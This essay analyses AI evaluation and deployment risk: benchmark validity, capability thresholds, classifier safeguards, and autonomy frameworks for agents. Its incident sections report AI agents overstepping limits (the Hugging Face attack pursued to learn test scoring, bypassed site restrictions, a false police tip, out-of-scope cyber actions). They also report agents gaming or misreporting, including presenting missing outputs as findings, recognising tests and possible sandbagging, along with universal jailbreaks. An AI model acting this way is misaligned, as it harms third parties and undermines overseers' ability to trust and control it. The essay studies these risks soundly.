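In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses estimates from real internal tasks to argue that benchmark horizons are badly misleading. He puts the 80% horizon on these tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons that forecasters extrapolate from general capability scores are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure.

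Part of that difference arises because METR times people who are new to the project, such as freelancers or recent hires, while Naam notes that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. If the companies' figures reflect their own experts' speed, the remaining gap would be three- to fourfold. Researchers also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which changes the mix of delegated tasks. Naam is right that a firm shouldn't read a benchmark horizon as the length of job it can hand over, but the comparison doesn't show that agents are 30 or 40 times less capable than METR found.

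Epoch AI tried a smaller version of the same exercise on its own jobs, such as planning research and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the agents' work by the standards they would apply to staff. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, but a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. This is less surprising given that an agent with an independent 65% chance of meeting each of ten requirements would meet all ten about 1% of the time.

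One of the failures would have been hard to spot from the finished report. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with such a low output limit that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. By contrast, Epoch AI removed the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including those two, and none met the standard for employees.

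### Why the results differ

Test tasks are tidier than real ones. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences: a program can score every test task, no other agents are involved, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake. Lee points out that real jobs also depend on other jobs, and that the goal may change halfway through. Witkin goes too far in concluding that we learn "almost nothing" from the benchmark about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers, because agents have also improved rapidly on the Remote Labor Index, which has none of METR's short coding exercises and uses human judges. The criticism is stronger against using an agent's time horizon to approve it for a particular role.

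Tidiness can also make tests easier for AI in particular, because tasks that are simple to run and score are the easiest for developers to use in reinforcement learning. METR therefore expects benchmarks to be easier for AI than real work in the same field, even if nobody has trained on the test itself.

In some tests, missing context instead makes an agent look better than it would at work. An agent in METR's suite starts with as little background as the people it is compared with, but at work it is compared with colleagues who know the firm. The import firm's clerks know that one supplier always lists weights with the packaging included. An agent without that information will file wrong declarations however capable it is. Someone could easily fix this by writing the rule down, so a failure of this kind is weak evidence about the model.

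Automatic scoring tends to overstate agents' performance. METR found that performance dropped substantially when it judged agents' work as a whole instead of by an algorithm. Replacing the algorithm with an AI judge may not help. The Remote Labor Index tried this, and the judge's score was almost three times too high for GPT-5.5 and about two and a half times too high for Opus 4.8. The judge ranked the models correctly, so a firm could use one to choose between agents, but not to decide whether the best agent is good enough. The Remote Labor Index attributes the inflated scores to agents' weakness at operating professional software. An AI judge shares that weakness, so it misses the faults that an AI worker is most likely to leave.

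Elicitation can make a test score too low or too high for a given customer. A customer with better tools than the testers may get more out of a model, and one with a smaller budget may get less. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes on one set of tasks with METR's older testing software and 78 minutes with the newer software. On the enlarged set, the two results were almost the same (116 and 119 minutes).

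The product may also contain more than the model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that when a leaderboard tested Fable 5.2 on the 122 tasks of Agents' Last Exam, a fallback model was used on nine of them, and the leaderboard left those nine out. This gives a fairer measure of Fable 5.2, but a customer would have received the fallback's work, so a firm testing a product should count it.

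Models that recognise a test create a different problem, because more realistic scoring won't fix it. An agent may notice that the company has an invented name, that the inbox holds a single email or that the task has an unusually neat ending. If it then behaves more carefully than it would at work, the test measures its behaviour under observation. Let *a* be the share of test runs that the agent recognises, *v* its rate of rule-breaking when it recognises a test and *w* its rate when it doesn't:

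measured rate = *av* + (1 − *a*)*w*

If an agent recognises 80% of test runs as tests and breaks no rules in those, but breaks a rule in 5% of the others, testers will measure a violation rate of 1%. In deployment, where the agent has no reason to suspect a test, the rate will be 5%. More test runs will reduce the random error in the estimate but won't bring it closer to 5%.

Nobody can observe *a* directly. Anthropic's newest models mentioned suspecting an evaluation more often than its other recent models did, but a model can suspect one without mentioning it, or mention it and behave no differently. Testers can compare the agent's behaviour in runs where it voiced a suspicion with its behaviour in runs where it did not. A large difference is a warning, but a small one is only mildly reassuring, because the agent may have silently recognised the test in some of the runs where it voiced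 no suspicion. The import firm has an advantage over a public benchmark because it can replay real shipments, including their untidy details, and later compare the agent's test records with its records at work.

### What a pass or a fail justifies

A high score on a public test of business workflows gives the import firm good reason to try its candidate agent, but not yet to let it file declarations alone, because the test didn't include the firm's suppliers, its approval rule or the customs website. The firm's next step is to replay past shipments in the copied environment, with the model version, scaffold, tools and budget it plans to use.

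Suppose the firm replays 300 independent shipments and finds no errors after checking for reward hacks. By the 3/*n* rule, the agent's failure rate on similar shipments is below 1%, with 95% confidence. This result supports letting the agent clear such shipments without approval if the firm can tolerate up to 100 errors in its 10,000 shipments a year. The result doesn't cover dangerous goods if none of the 300 shipments contained any, or a website that changes its forms next month. It is also weak evidence about how the agent would respond to a supplier who tries to deceive it, unless some of the replayed invoices were fraudulent.

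If the agent instead gets 30 of the 300 wrong, its true failure rate is probably between 7% and 14%, and the firm shouldn't let this version work alone on that mix of shipments. Before rejecting the agent altogether, someone should read the records of the failed runs. If 25 of the failures come from one supplier's weights, a written rule may fix them. If the agent ran out of budget, the firm can raise the limit and see whether the extra successes are worth the cost. If the agent misjudged which tariff code applied, the firm can give that step to a clerk and let the agent do the rest. After any change, the firm should test the agent again on shipments that weren't used to find the fault.

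A failed test is weaker evidence that a model *can't* do something. The testers may have chosen a poor scaffold or stopped too early, and the next user may try harder. If the import firm wrongly concludes that a model can't do a task, it misses out on a useful tool. The same mistake is far more serious when a developer releases a model because a failed test suggested it couldn't break into a computer network.

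## When strength in one area makes the whole system risky to release

A firm that gives an AI system a job worries mostly about the weakest ability the job requires, but a developer that releases a model to the public worries mostly about the harmful tasks the model does best. Malicious users will choose those tasks, and the model's failures elsewhere may not get in their way.

Developers' safety frameworks therefore use *capability thresholds*. A threshold is a level of one dangerous ability at which the developer plans to add safeguards, restrict access or hold the model back. If *aᵢ* is the system's level in dangerous ability *i*, and *tᵢ* is the threshold for it, the rule is

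act if *aᵢ* ≥ *tᵢ* for any *i*

Suppose a developer rates ten abilities from 0 to 5 and sets a hacking score of 4 as the threshold for safeguards. A system that scores 5 for hacking and 2 for everything else triggers the safeguards, although its average is 2.3. A system that scores 3.5 for everything has a higher average but doesn't trigger them.

Morris and colleagues observe that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all use their frameworks to look for spikes of this kind, for example in cyber capability or in help with biological weapons. They want developers to track the general floor as well, because a complex attack needs reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together. A system with even abilities might get further with such an attack than one that specialises in hacking, and a threshold for each ability would miss this. Testing whole attacks as well as single skills would reduce the problem.

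Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is now in its third version. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and senior executives, the board and an oversight trust can veto big advances in capability. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes changes to two thresholds, one for automating AI research and one for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Cyberattacks are not among the report's main threat models, although they were the main reason the company held back its strongest model in the spring.

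Crossing a threshold doesn't automatically stop a release. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls the policy a plan of action because Anthropic can change it at any time. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complains that the third version dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk, whatever its competitors did. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. In practice, outsiders have to judge the case that Anthropic publishes for each decision.

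### One model, two releases

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026. In April, through the Project Glasswing programme, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or maintain critical software. At that point, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a wider release.

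In June, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 was for everyone, and Mythos 5, which lacked the cyber safeguards, was for the Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's announcement, separate AI systems called *classifiers* check Fable 5 requests for those that involve cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or *distillation* (using a model's answers to train a rival). When they flag a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user gets a notice. This limits ordinary users' access to the model's dangerous strengths without affecting its other capabilities.

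The biology safeguards were especially broad because the model had abilities it hadn't been specifically trained for. For example, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of weapons-related questions, but it was no longer certain that this was enough, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model.

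In one test of the cyber safeguards, classifiers blocked responses and Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks, but nobody tried to evade the safeguards. An outside partner later tried to evade them with 30 publicly known techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single requests. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets past the safeguards on many different requests. They found none in more than 1,000 hours.

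Universal jailbreaks matter because a cyberattack takes many requests. If a classifier missed 20% of harmful requests at random, an attack that needed ten of them would get through about once in ten million attempts (0.2¹⁰). With a universal jailbreak, an attacker can use the same disguise to get all ten requests past the classifier.

A thousand hours without a success provides only limited reassurance. If discoveries come at a steady rate, the result is compatible with up to about three per 1,000 hours of similar effort, by the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule, and criminals could easily spend more time than that between them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough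 that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. It began keeping data from these models for 30 days partly for that purpose.

Safeguards can also have unnoticed gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which worsened its retrospective assessment of one kind of chemical and biological risk. Good results in a launch test wouldn't have revealed such a gap.

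### The cost of blocking harmless requests

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Most of those sessions were probably harmless. If one session in 10,000 is malicious and the safeguards trigger in 5%, 500 of every 10,000 sessions fall back to the weaker model, and at most one of the 500 is malicious. The user still gets an answer, so each mistake does less harm than a mistaken refusal would.

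The 5% is also an average across all users. A law firm might never see a fallback, while a biology laboratory that bought Fable 5 at launch was getting Opus 4.8 for most of its questions. Amodei, who trained as a biologist, says that biologists joke about how restrictive the classifiers are and that competitors use the restrictions to win customers. He argues that a developer can't block nearly all dangerous requests without also blocking a significant number of harmless ones. That is true of any given classifier, because lowering the threshold for flagging a request blocks more requests of both kinds. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error, but Amodei says that months of work have not solved the problem.

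Anthropic later updated the biology safeguards. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* page says the update substantially reduced false alarms but gives no figures. Fable 5.2 sends flagged biology requests to Opus 5, a stronger model than the original fallback, but still sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Security teams and life scientists can apply for versions with adjusted safeguards.

The newer scores also show how quickly a dangerous peak can spread to ordinary products.

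| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5, without safeguards | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| Finding known software flaws again (CVE Rediscovery) | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Protein design | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

Without safeguards, Anthropic's everyday model, Opus 5.5, outperforms the restricted Mythos 5.1 on all three tests. This is presumably why flagged cybersecurity requests still go to a much older Opus model. It also means a developer has to test every new model, including the cheaper ones, against the thresholds.

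Axios points out that Anthropic went from considering all existing safeguards inadequate to a public launch in less than three months. That alone doesn't show that the safeguards were weak, but Anthropic both decided they were ready and stood to profit from the launch. Amodei replies that the delay probably lost Anthropic a large part of a lead of several months, and gave many companies time to secure their systems before such models became widely available. He doesn't say how many attacks this prevented, which would be very hard to estimate.

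### Whether a patchy system is more dangerous or less

Morris and colleagues propose two opposing hypotheses about uneven systems. The *Golem problem*, named after the clay servant of Jewish legend, is that a system with superhuman ability in a narrow area but little common sense might pursue its goal without anticipating the consequences, or help someone it should have turned away. The *specialist hypothesis* is that a very uneven system is less likely than a more even one to escape human control, because it can't carry out a complex plan across several fields without people to fill its gaps. Morris and colleagues offer no data for either hypothesis and call for research on both.

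The Golem problem and the specialist hypothesis can both be true, because the first concerns accidents and misuse, while the second concerns a system acting alone. Uneven capabilities give little protection against misuse if the malicious user has the abilities the system lacks. A criminal who is good at choosing victims and laundering money may need help only with the hacking.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is a better test of the specialist hypothesis because no person was directing it. OpenAI agents broke into the platform while taking a cybersecurity test. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the testers scored them. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails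 as models grow more capable* reports that OpenAI likewise described the models as focused on solving the evaluation.

This looks very much like the Golem problem. The agents were skilled enough to break into another company's systems, and they did so for a test result. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is sceptical of most talk of AI catastrophe and sees little evidence that the agents were acting of their own volition. But a narrow goal, a strong skill and poor judgement about means are enough to create the Golem problem, with or without volition, and the article accepts that software can do terrible damage without being self-aware.

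The incident weakens the specialist hypothesis. The agents carried out a coordinated operation with many steps despite the gaps in their abilities. The number of agents may have helped. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 0.1% chance of finding a way past some barrier, the chance that at least one would find it would be about 70%. A shared message board would then let the others use the discovery. A group of individually unreliable agents can therefore be quite likely to succeed.

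Still, the operation was mostly hacking, which the agents were good at. It provides little evidence about whether they could carry out a plan that also required, say, months of deception or laboratory work. The specialist hypothesis may hold for such plans, but it is no safeguard when a plan requires only skills the agents are strong in.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, some involving US government websites. In most, a model worked around a restriction instead of stopping, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool and used a flaw in the university's server to finish its calculations. In another, testers told Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model, to stop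 before the final submission of a form. It submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam on 18 July, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic didn't discover the tip until 28 September.

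Only the university case required much technical skill. Almost any agent that can use a browser could have made Haiku's mistakes, and restricting the strongest models to trusted users would not have prevented them. Poor judgement can therefore cause an accident even when no capability is dangerously strong, though a model's strongest capabilities affect how much damage is possible. Anthropic considers the impact of all these cases minimal, and has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

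Some more serious incidents are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error connected them to the open internet. A model that believes this may attack a real company without meaning to harm anyone. According to Calvin, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that a misconfiguration best explained the incidents, and later walked back the letter.

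That explanation doesn't work for a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The true rate for runs of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The testers had turned off the cyber safeguards that protect the public version, Fable 5, so the figure is not an estimate for that version. It is more relevant to the trusted organisations that use Mythos 5 without those safeguards.

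Counts of known incidents also depend on how well developers search for them. Anthropic found three of its four cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

### Safety arguments that rest on inability

A developer can give three kinds of reason for thinking that a model won't cause a catastrophe by itself. The model may be unable to, it may have no tendency to try, or safeguards may stop it. In simplified form,

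chance of catastrophe = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(safeguards fail, if it tries)

If the three values are 2%, 20% and 50%, the chance is 0.2%. If the first value rises to 100% because the model is certainly able, the chance is 10%, even though the model behaves no worse and the safeguards are no weaker. These numbers are invented, but they show how much can depend on the first factor.

An *inability argument* relies on the model lacking a capability it would need to cause a given harm. It is a good argument when the model falls far short of that capability. If a model can't write a working program, evaluators can rule out that it will take over a data centre without studying its motives. Another advantage is that the argument doesn't require anyone to trust the model.

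Much of the case that recent models pose little risk has depended on their limited capabilities. In METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes considered the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

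A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had similarly relied in part on Claude Opus 4's limited capabilities when it agreed that the model posed little risk of sabotage. Models have become far more capable since then, so limited capability is now a much weaker reason to consider the risk low. Anthropic raised its own estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August.

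An argument that a system is safe because it lacks some ability fails once the system gains that ability, which can happen abruptly. Suppose a harmful plan needs three abilities, with success rates of 95%, 95% and 2%. If success at each is independent of the others, the whole plan works 1.8% of the time. Raising both strong abilities to 99% increases that to only 2.0%, while raising the weak one to 90% instead increases it to 81%. Someone who tested only the whole plan would see almost no progress for months and then a large jump. Testing each ability separately would give earlier warning, if the testers know which abilities the plan requires.

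The missing ability can come from a new model, but also from better software around the existing one, from a person, or from other agents, as the Hugging Face incident suggests. In the biology exercise described at the start, poor judgement seemed to be part of what held Mythos 5.2 back, and an experienced biologist could provide some of the judgement it lacked.

Faster progress makes these arguments go out of date sooner. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times. A dangerous ability that was a year away at the old pace would now be about six months away, or four at the top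 of the range. Risk reports come three to six months apart, so an argument that is sound in one report could fail before the next. Judgement might improve more slowly than performance on well-specified tasks, so a weakness in judgement could last longer, but nobody has measured its rate of improvement well.

Evidence that a model is unable to do something has also become weaker as models have improved. Automated AI research is the clearest case. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The model had already reached the top of the relevant tests, so they could no longer show what it was unable to do, and the judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this judgement.

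By November METR had much better access, including a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" seems to have been crossed already. A warning threshold should be crossed before the danger arrives, so these views are consistent with low risk in July, but they suggest that the case for low risk can't rely on the models' lack of capability for much longer.

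An inability argument, which claims that a system is safe because it can't do serious harm, would depend on the system's weaknesses. Outsiders can't easily check how much longer those weaknesses will last. METR found no bottleneck that would stop AI-assisted research from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the individual bottlenecks.

A model could also hide what it can do. Kumari reports Anthropic's concern that models might *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities, because a person told them to or for reasons of their own. The August report argues that strong hidden capabilities are unlikely, but lists the possibility among its limitations. Sandbagging would make a strong capability look weak, which is the most dangerous mistake an inability argument can contain.

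### When the problem is what the system tends to do

In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more prone to deception and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

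These failings concern the model's propensities rather than its capabilities. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, and in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which is presumably at least as capable as the shelved GPT-6.1. A capability threshold would therefore have been a poor way to distinguish GPT-6.1 from the versions before and after it.

Anthropic had the reverse problem with Mythos. In its automated assessment, Mythos 5 showed about as little misaligned behaviour as Opus 4.8, which was already public, but the company restricted it because of what people could do with it. Vetting customers is a sensible response, since most attackers won't pass. Vetting would have helped much less with GPT-6.1, because a model can exceed its instructions even when the customer is honest. Mythos 5 itself overstepped in nine runs for the UK AI Security Institute, which was about as trustworthy a user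 as it could have had.

A model's propensity to misbehave is harder to establish than its capability, because no number of well-behaved runs proves that it will never misbehave. Models that recognise tests make this worse, and so can testing new versions until one passes. If an unsafe version has a 10% chance of passing a set of alignment tests by luck, a developer that tries five such versions has about a 41% chance that at least one passes. Keeping some tests back for the final candidate lowers that risk.

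For now, customers have to take much of this on trust. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and said that the companies building this technology aren't being nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz quotes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* as saying that rules alone won't fix this and that the companies' culture also has to change.

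## Deciding how much autonomy to allow

Customers decide what a system may do once it arrives, even though they can't fix the developer's safety culture. This decision sets the system's *permitted autonomy*, which is what it may do without approval, as distinct from what it is able to do. A customer might require a very capable invoice agent to ask before every payment, but let a mediocre agent run unattended if all it can do is sort the post.

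### Levels named after the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision. A developer can choose how much the user takes part without changing the model, its tools or its environment. The paper defines five levels, each named after the user's role. The invoice examples below are invented.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | An invoice agent at this level |
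|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for single steps | Adds up a column when a clerk asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work and can take over at any time | Checks totals while the clerk handles disputes |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice while the agent plans and does most of the work | Works through a batch and asks how to treat a late delivery |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential | Works through a batch and asks before large payments |
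| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can shut the agent down | Pays every invoice by itself |

A high autonomy level doesn't necessarily mean high risk. An agent whose only tool is a calculator could do little damage even at level 5. A lower level doesn't guarantee safety either. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous is about as risky as one that needs none. They also ask how an agent at level 4 would know which of its actions are consequential, and an uneven agent could be bad at judging this.

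"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that a third party, such as a government institute, issue *autonomy certificates*. A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an *autonomy case*, which is an argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below that level. The certifier would then run private tests. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it. The certificate would show only that the agent involves people as much as its developer promised, not how often the agent makes mistakes when people aren't involved.

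Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an *assisted evaluation*. The agent first attempts the tasks alone. If it misses a set pass rate, a person gives approvals, then advice, then more hands-on help until it passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. This can take five rounds, although testers can save time by starting at the level they expect.

An uneven agent might pass alone on routine invoices, need advice on disputed ones, and fail on changed bank details even with advice. A single autonomy level for the whole test would hide these differences, so the firm should run the rounds separately for each task type and set separate permissions.

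### What a system can do and what it may do

Companies already separate ability from authority for people. A new accountant may be able to approve a £1 million payment but have no authority to do so. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents at ExxonMobil, with one scale for capability (C1 to C5) and another for permission (A1 to A5).

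| Level | What the system can do (C) | What it may do (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a result when someone calls it | Do one bounded task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise | Recommend, while people take every action |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to finish a set task | Carry out a workflow under supervision, with approval or a way to reverse or limit the damage |
| 4 | Plan and finish open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving the steps |
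| 5 | Run a whole operation and adapt to events | Make decisions alone under policies that people set beforehand |

The flowchart starts with capability, which sets the highest permission level available. A system rated C3 for capability can get at most permission level A3. Reviewers then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable, and choose a lower level if it isn't. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the company shouldn't deploy the system in its current form.

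Two of the company's systems operate one level below their ceiling. The first, which finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, is capable of C4 but works at A3 because an unsupervised repair can corrupt other data. The second helps engineers review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but may only advise, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down a well. Zheng and colleagues argue that a human can catch a flawed recommendation, though this protection depends on how often humans do so, and they accept that bad advice can make human decisions worse.

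The framework has two gaps when a system's capabilities are uneven. A single C level averages the system's strengths and weaknesses, so a "senior operator" at C4 may still be very bad at one part of the job. The flowchart also leaves its most important question, whether the risk is acceptable, to the company's existing risk assessment.

### Operating limits, as for self-driving cars

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) explains that self-driving levels depend on three things: how restricted the car's surroundings are, who is responsible for the driving, and who takes over when something goes wrong. Engineers call the first the *operational design domain*, which might cover certain streets in dry weather below a certain speed. At level 4 on the industry's scale, a car needs no human to take over as long as it stays inside its domain. A level 5 car would have no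 such restriction.

Limiting autonomy to a defined domain suits software with uneven capabilities. The import firm could let its agent work alone on invoices that come from known suppliers, are for less than £5,000 and don't change any bank details, and send everything else to a clerk. Zheng and colleagues fairly object that scales like the one for cars mix capability with permission, but the firm can define a domain without using such a scale.

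The comparison with self-driving cars is weakest when a system leaves the conditions it was approved for. A car can usually detect that it has left its mapped streets, but an agent may miss a change of bank details in the third paragraph of a chatty email. It is therefore safer for ordinary software to enforce the limit. For example, the payment system can refuse any account number that isn't already on file, whether or not the agent detects the change.

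Testers can check for some of these limits by reading an agent's code, without running it. Cihon and colleagues scored ten applications built with AutoGen, a toolkit for making agents. Eight could run arbitrary code and seven never consulted the user after starting, though several were general platforms whose users could add their own limits. The three raters agreed fairly well overall but poorly on which actions an application could take, because developers often add tools that are hard to spot.

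Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, combine such limits in an *operational envelope*. It lists the actions an agent may take, the subjects it may deal with, the conditions that must always hold, the regulations that apply and the level of autonomy. An agent that checks for money laundering might be allowed to flag a transaction and file a report, but not to approve a loan. More autonomy requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark. The agent then gets a certificate marked approved, conditional or rejected.

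Any such verdict depends on what the tests cover. Tuan and Sanyal generated scenarios from a structured description of each industry and its rules. These covered only 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, though that was more than the 33.1% covered by scenarios based on invented users. The researchers also ran an agent at a Vietnamese bank in *shadow mode*, where its output has no effect. The agent handled 27 new customers correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a setting dropped the accents from Vietnamese names.

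### Calculating the expected loss

A firm can partly answer the question that the flowchart leaves open by estimating what the system's errors would cost. For each task type, it multiplies four numbers and then adds up the results:

expected loss per case = Σ *s* × *e* × (1 − *c*) × *k*

Here *s* is the task type's share of the work, *e* the error rate, *c* the catch rate and *k* the cost of an error that gets through. The following figures are invented.

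| Task type | Share | Error rate | Cost of an error | Expected loss without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine invoices | 90% | 1% | £50 | £0.45 |
| Disputed invoices | 9% | 10% | £500 | £4.50 |
| Changed bank details | 1% | 20% | £50,000 | £100.00 |
| **Total** | | | | **£104.95** |

The agent gets 98% of all invoices right, but it still needs some review because 95% of the expected loss comes from the 1% of invoices with changed bank details. If a clerk reviews only those invoices and catches 95% of the errors, the expected loss from them falls from £100 to £5, and the total falls to £9.95.

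The firm can use the same numbers to decide which other cases to review. Reviewing a case saves *e* × *c* × *k* on average, ignoring any right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. That is £9,500 for a change of bank details. If reviewers catch 60% of errors on the other two types, it is £30 for a disputed invoice and 30p for a routine one. If a review costs £5, the firm should also review disputed invoices, but not routine ones.

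The result depends on how accurate its inputs are. If the 20% error rate came from two errors in ten test cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%, and the total without review could be from about £18 to £283. That range is too wide to budget from. The firm should still review the bank details at either extreme, because even at a 3% error rate each review saves more than £1,000.

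### Harms that need a fixed limit

A firm can have a ruinous year even when the expected loss is £9.95. Suppose it handles 10,000 invoices a year and 100 of them change bank details. On average, the agent gets 20 of those wrong and the clerk misses one of the agent's errors, so the firm loses £50,000 a year. If the errors are independent, there is about an 8% chance that the clerk misses three or more in a year, which would lose the firm at least £150,000. A large company could easily absorb a £150,000 loss, but a small one might have to close.

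Severe harms therefore need a limit that savings elsewhere can't offset. The developers' capability thresholds work this way, and so do separate minimums for each dimension of reliability. The import firm could cap the size of any payment the agent makes alone, or have a clerk phone the supplier on a number already on file. It could also hold payments to new accounts for two days, which would give people time to reverse an error, though it wouldn't make the agent more accurate.

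Fixed limits also help when a firm can't estimate the numbers the formula needs. By the 3/*n* rule, a firm would need 300,000 cases without a catastrophic error to show that such errors happen less than once in 100,000 cases. And some harms, such as a death, have no agreed price.

Fraud can also make the calculation wrong, because the calculation assumes a fixed mix of tasks. A thief who discovers that the agent accepts forged bank details will send more of them. If the share of invoices with changed bank details rises from 1% to 3%, the expected loss from them triples to £300, even though the agent performs no worse than before.

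### Why safe use stays uneven

Chawla, Singh and colleagues argue in *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains* that AI's risks are uneven as well as its abilities, because tasks differ in how serious an error would be, how easily someone can check the work and how exposed it is to attack. Improving the model does not automatically even out any of these differences.

In the invoice example, suppose a new model gets only 1% of every task type wrong, so its profile is perfectly even. Without review, the expected loss falls from £104.95 to £5.90, but £5 of the remaining loss comes from changed bank details, so the firm would still have a reason to handle those changes differently from other tasks.

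To measure this second kind of unevenness, Chawla and colleagues had six AI models rate 609 tasks from 27 computer occupations. The models scored each task from 0 to 5 on how much time or money an expert would save by using AI, and from 0 to 5 on how much risk the AI would add. Average savings scores ranged from 2.70 to 4.13 across occupations, while average risk scores ranged more widely, from 1.50 to 4.16. Health informatics specialists and document managers had almost the same savings scores (3.71 and 3.74), but the specialists' risk score was 3.58 and the managers' was 2.69. Of the 74 high-risk tasks, about three-quarters involved security measures or testing for vulnerabilities.

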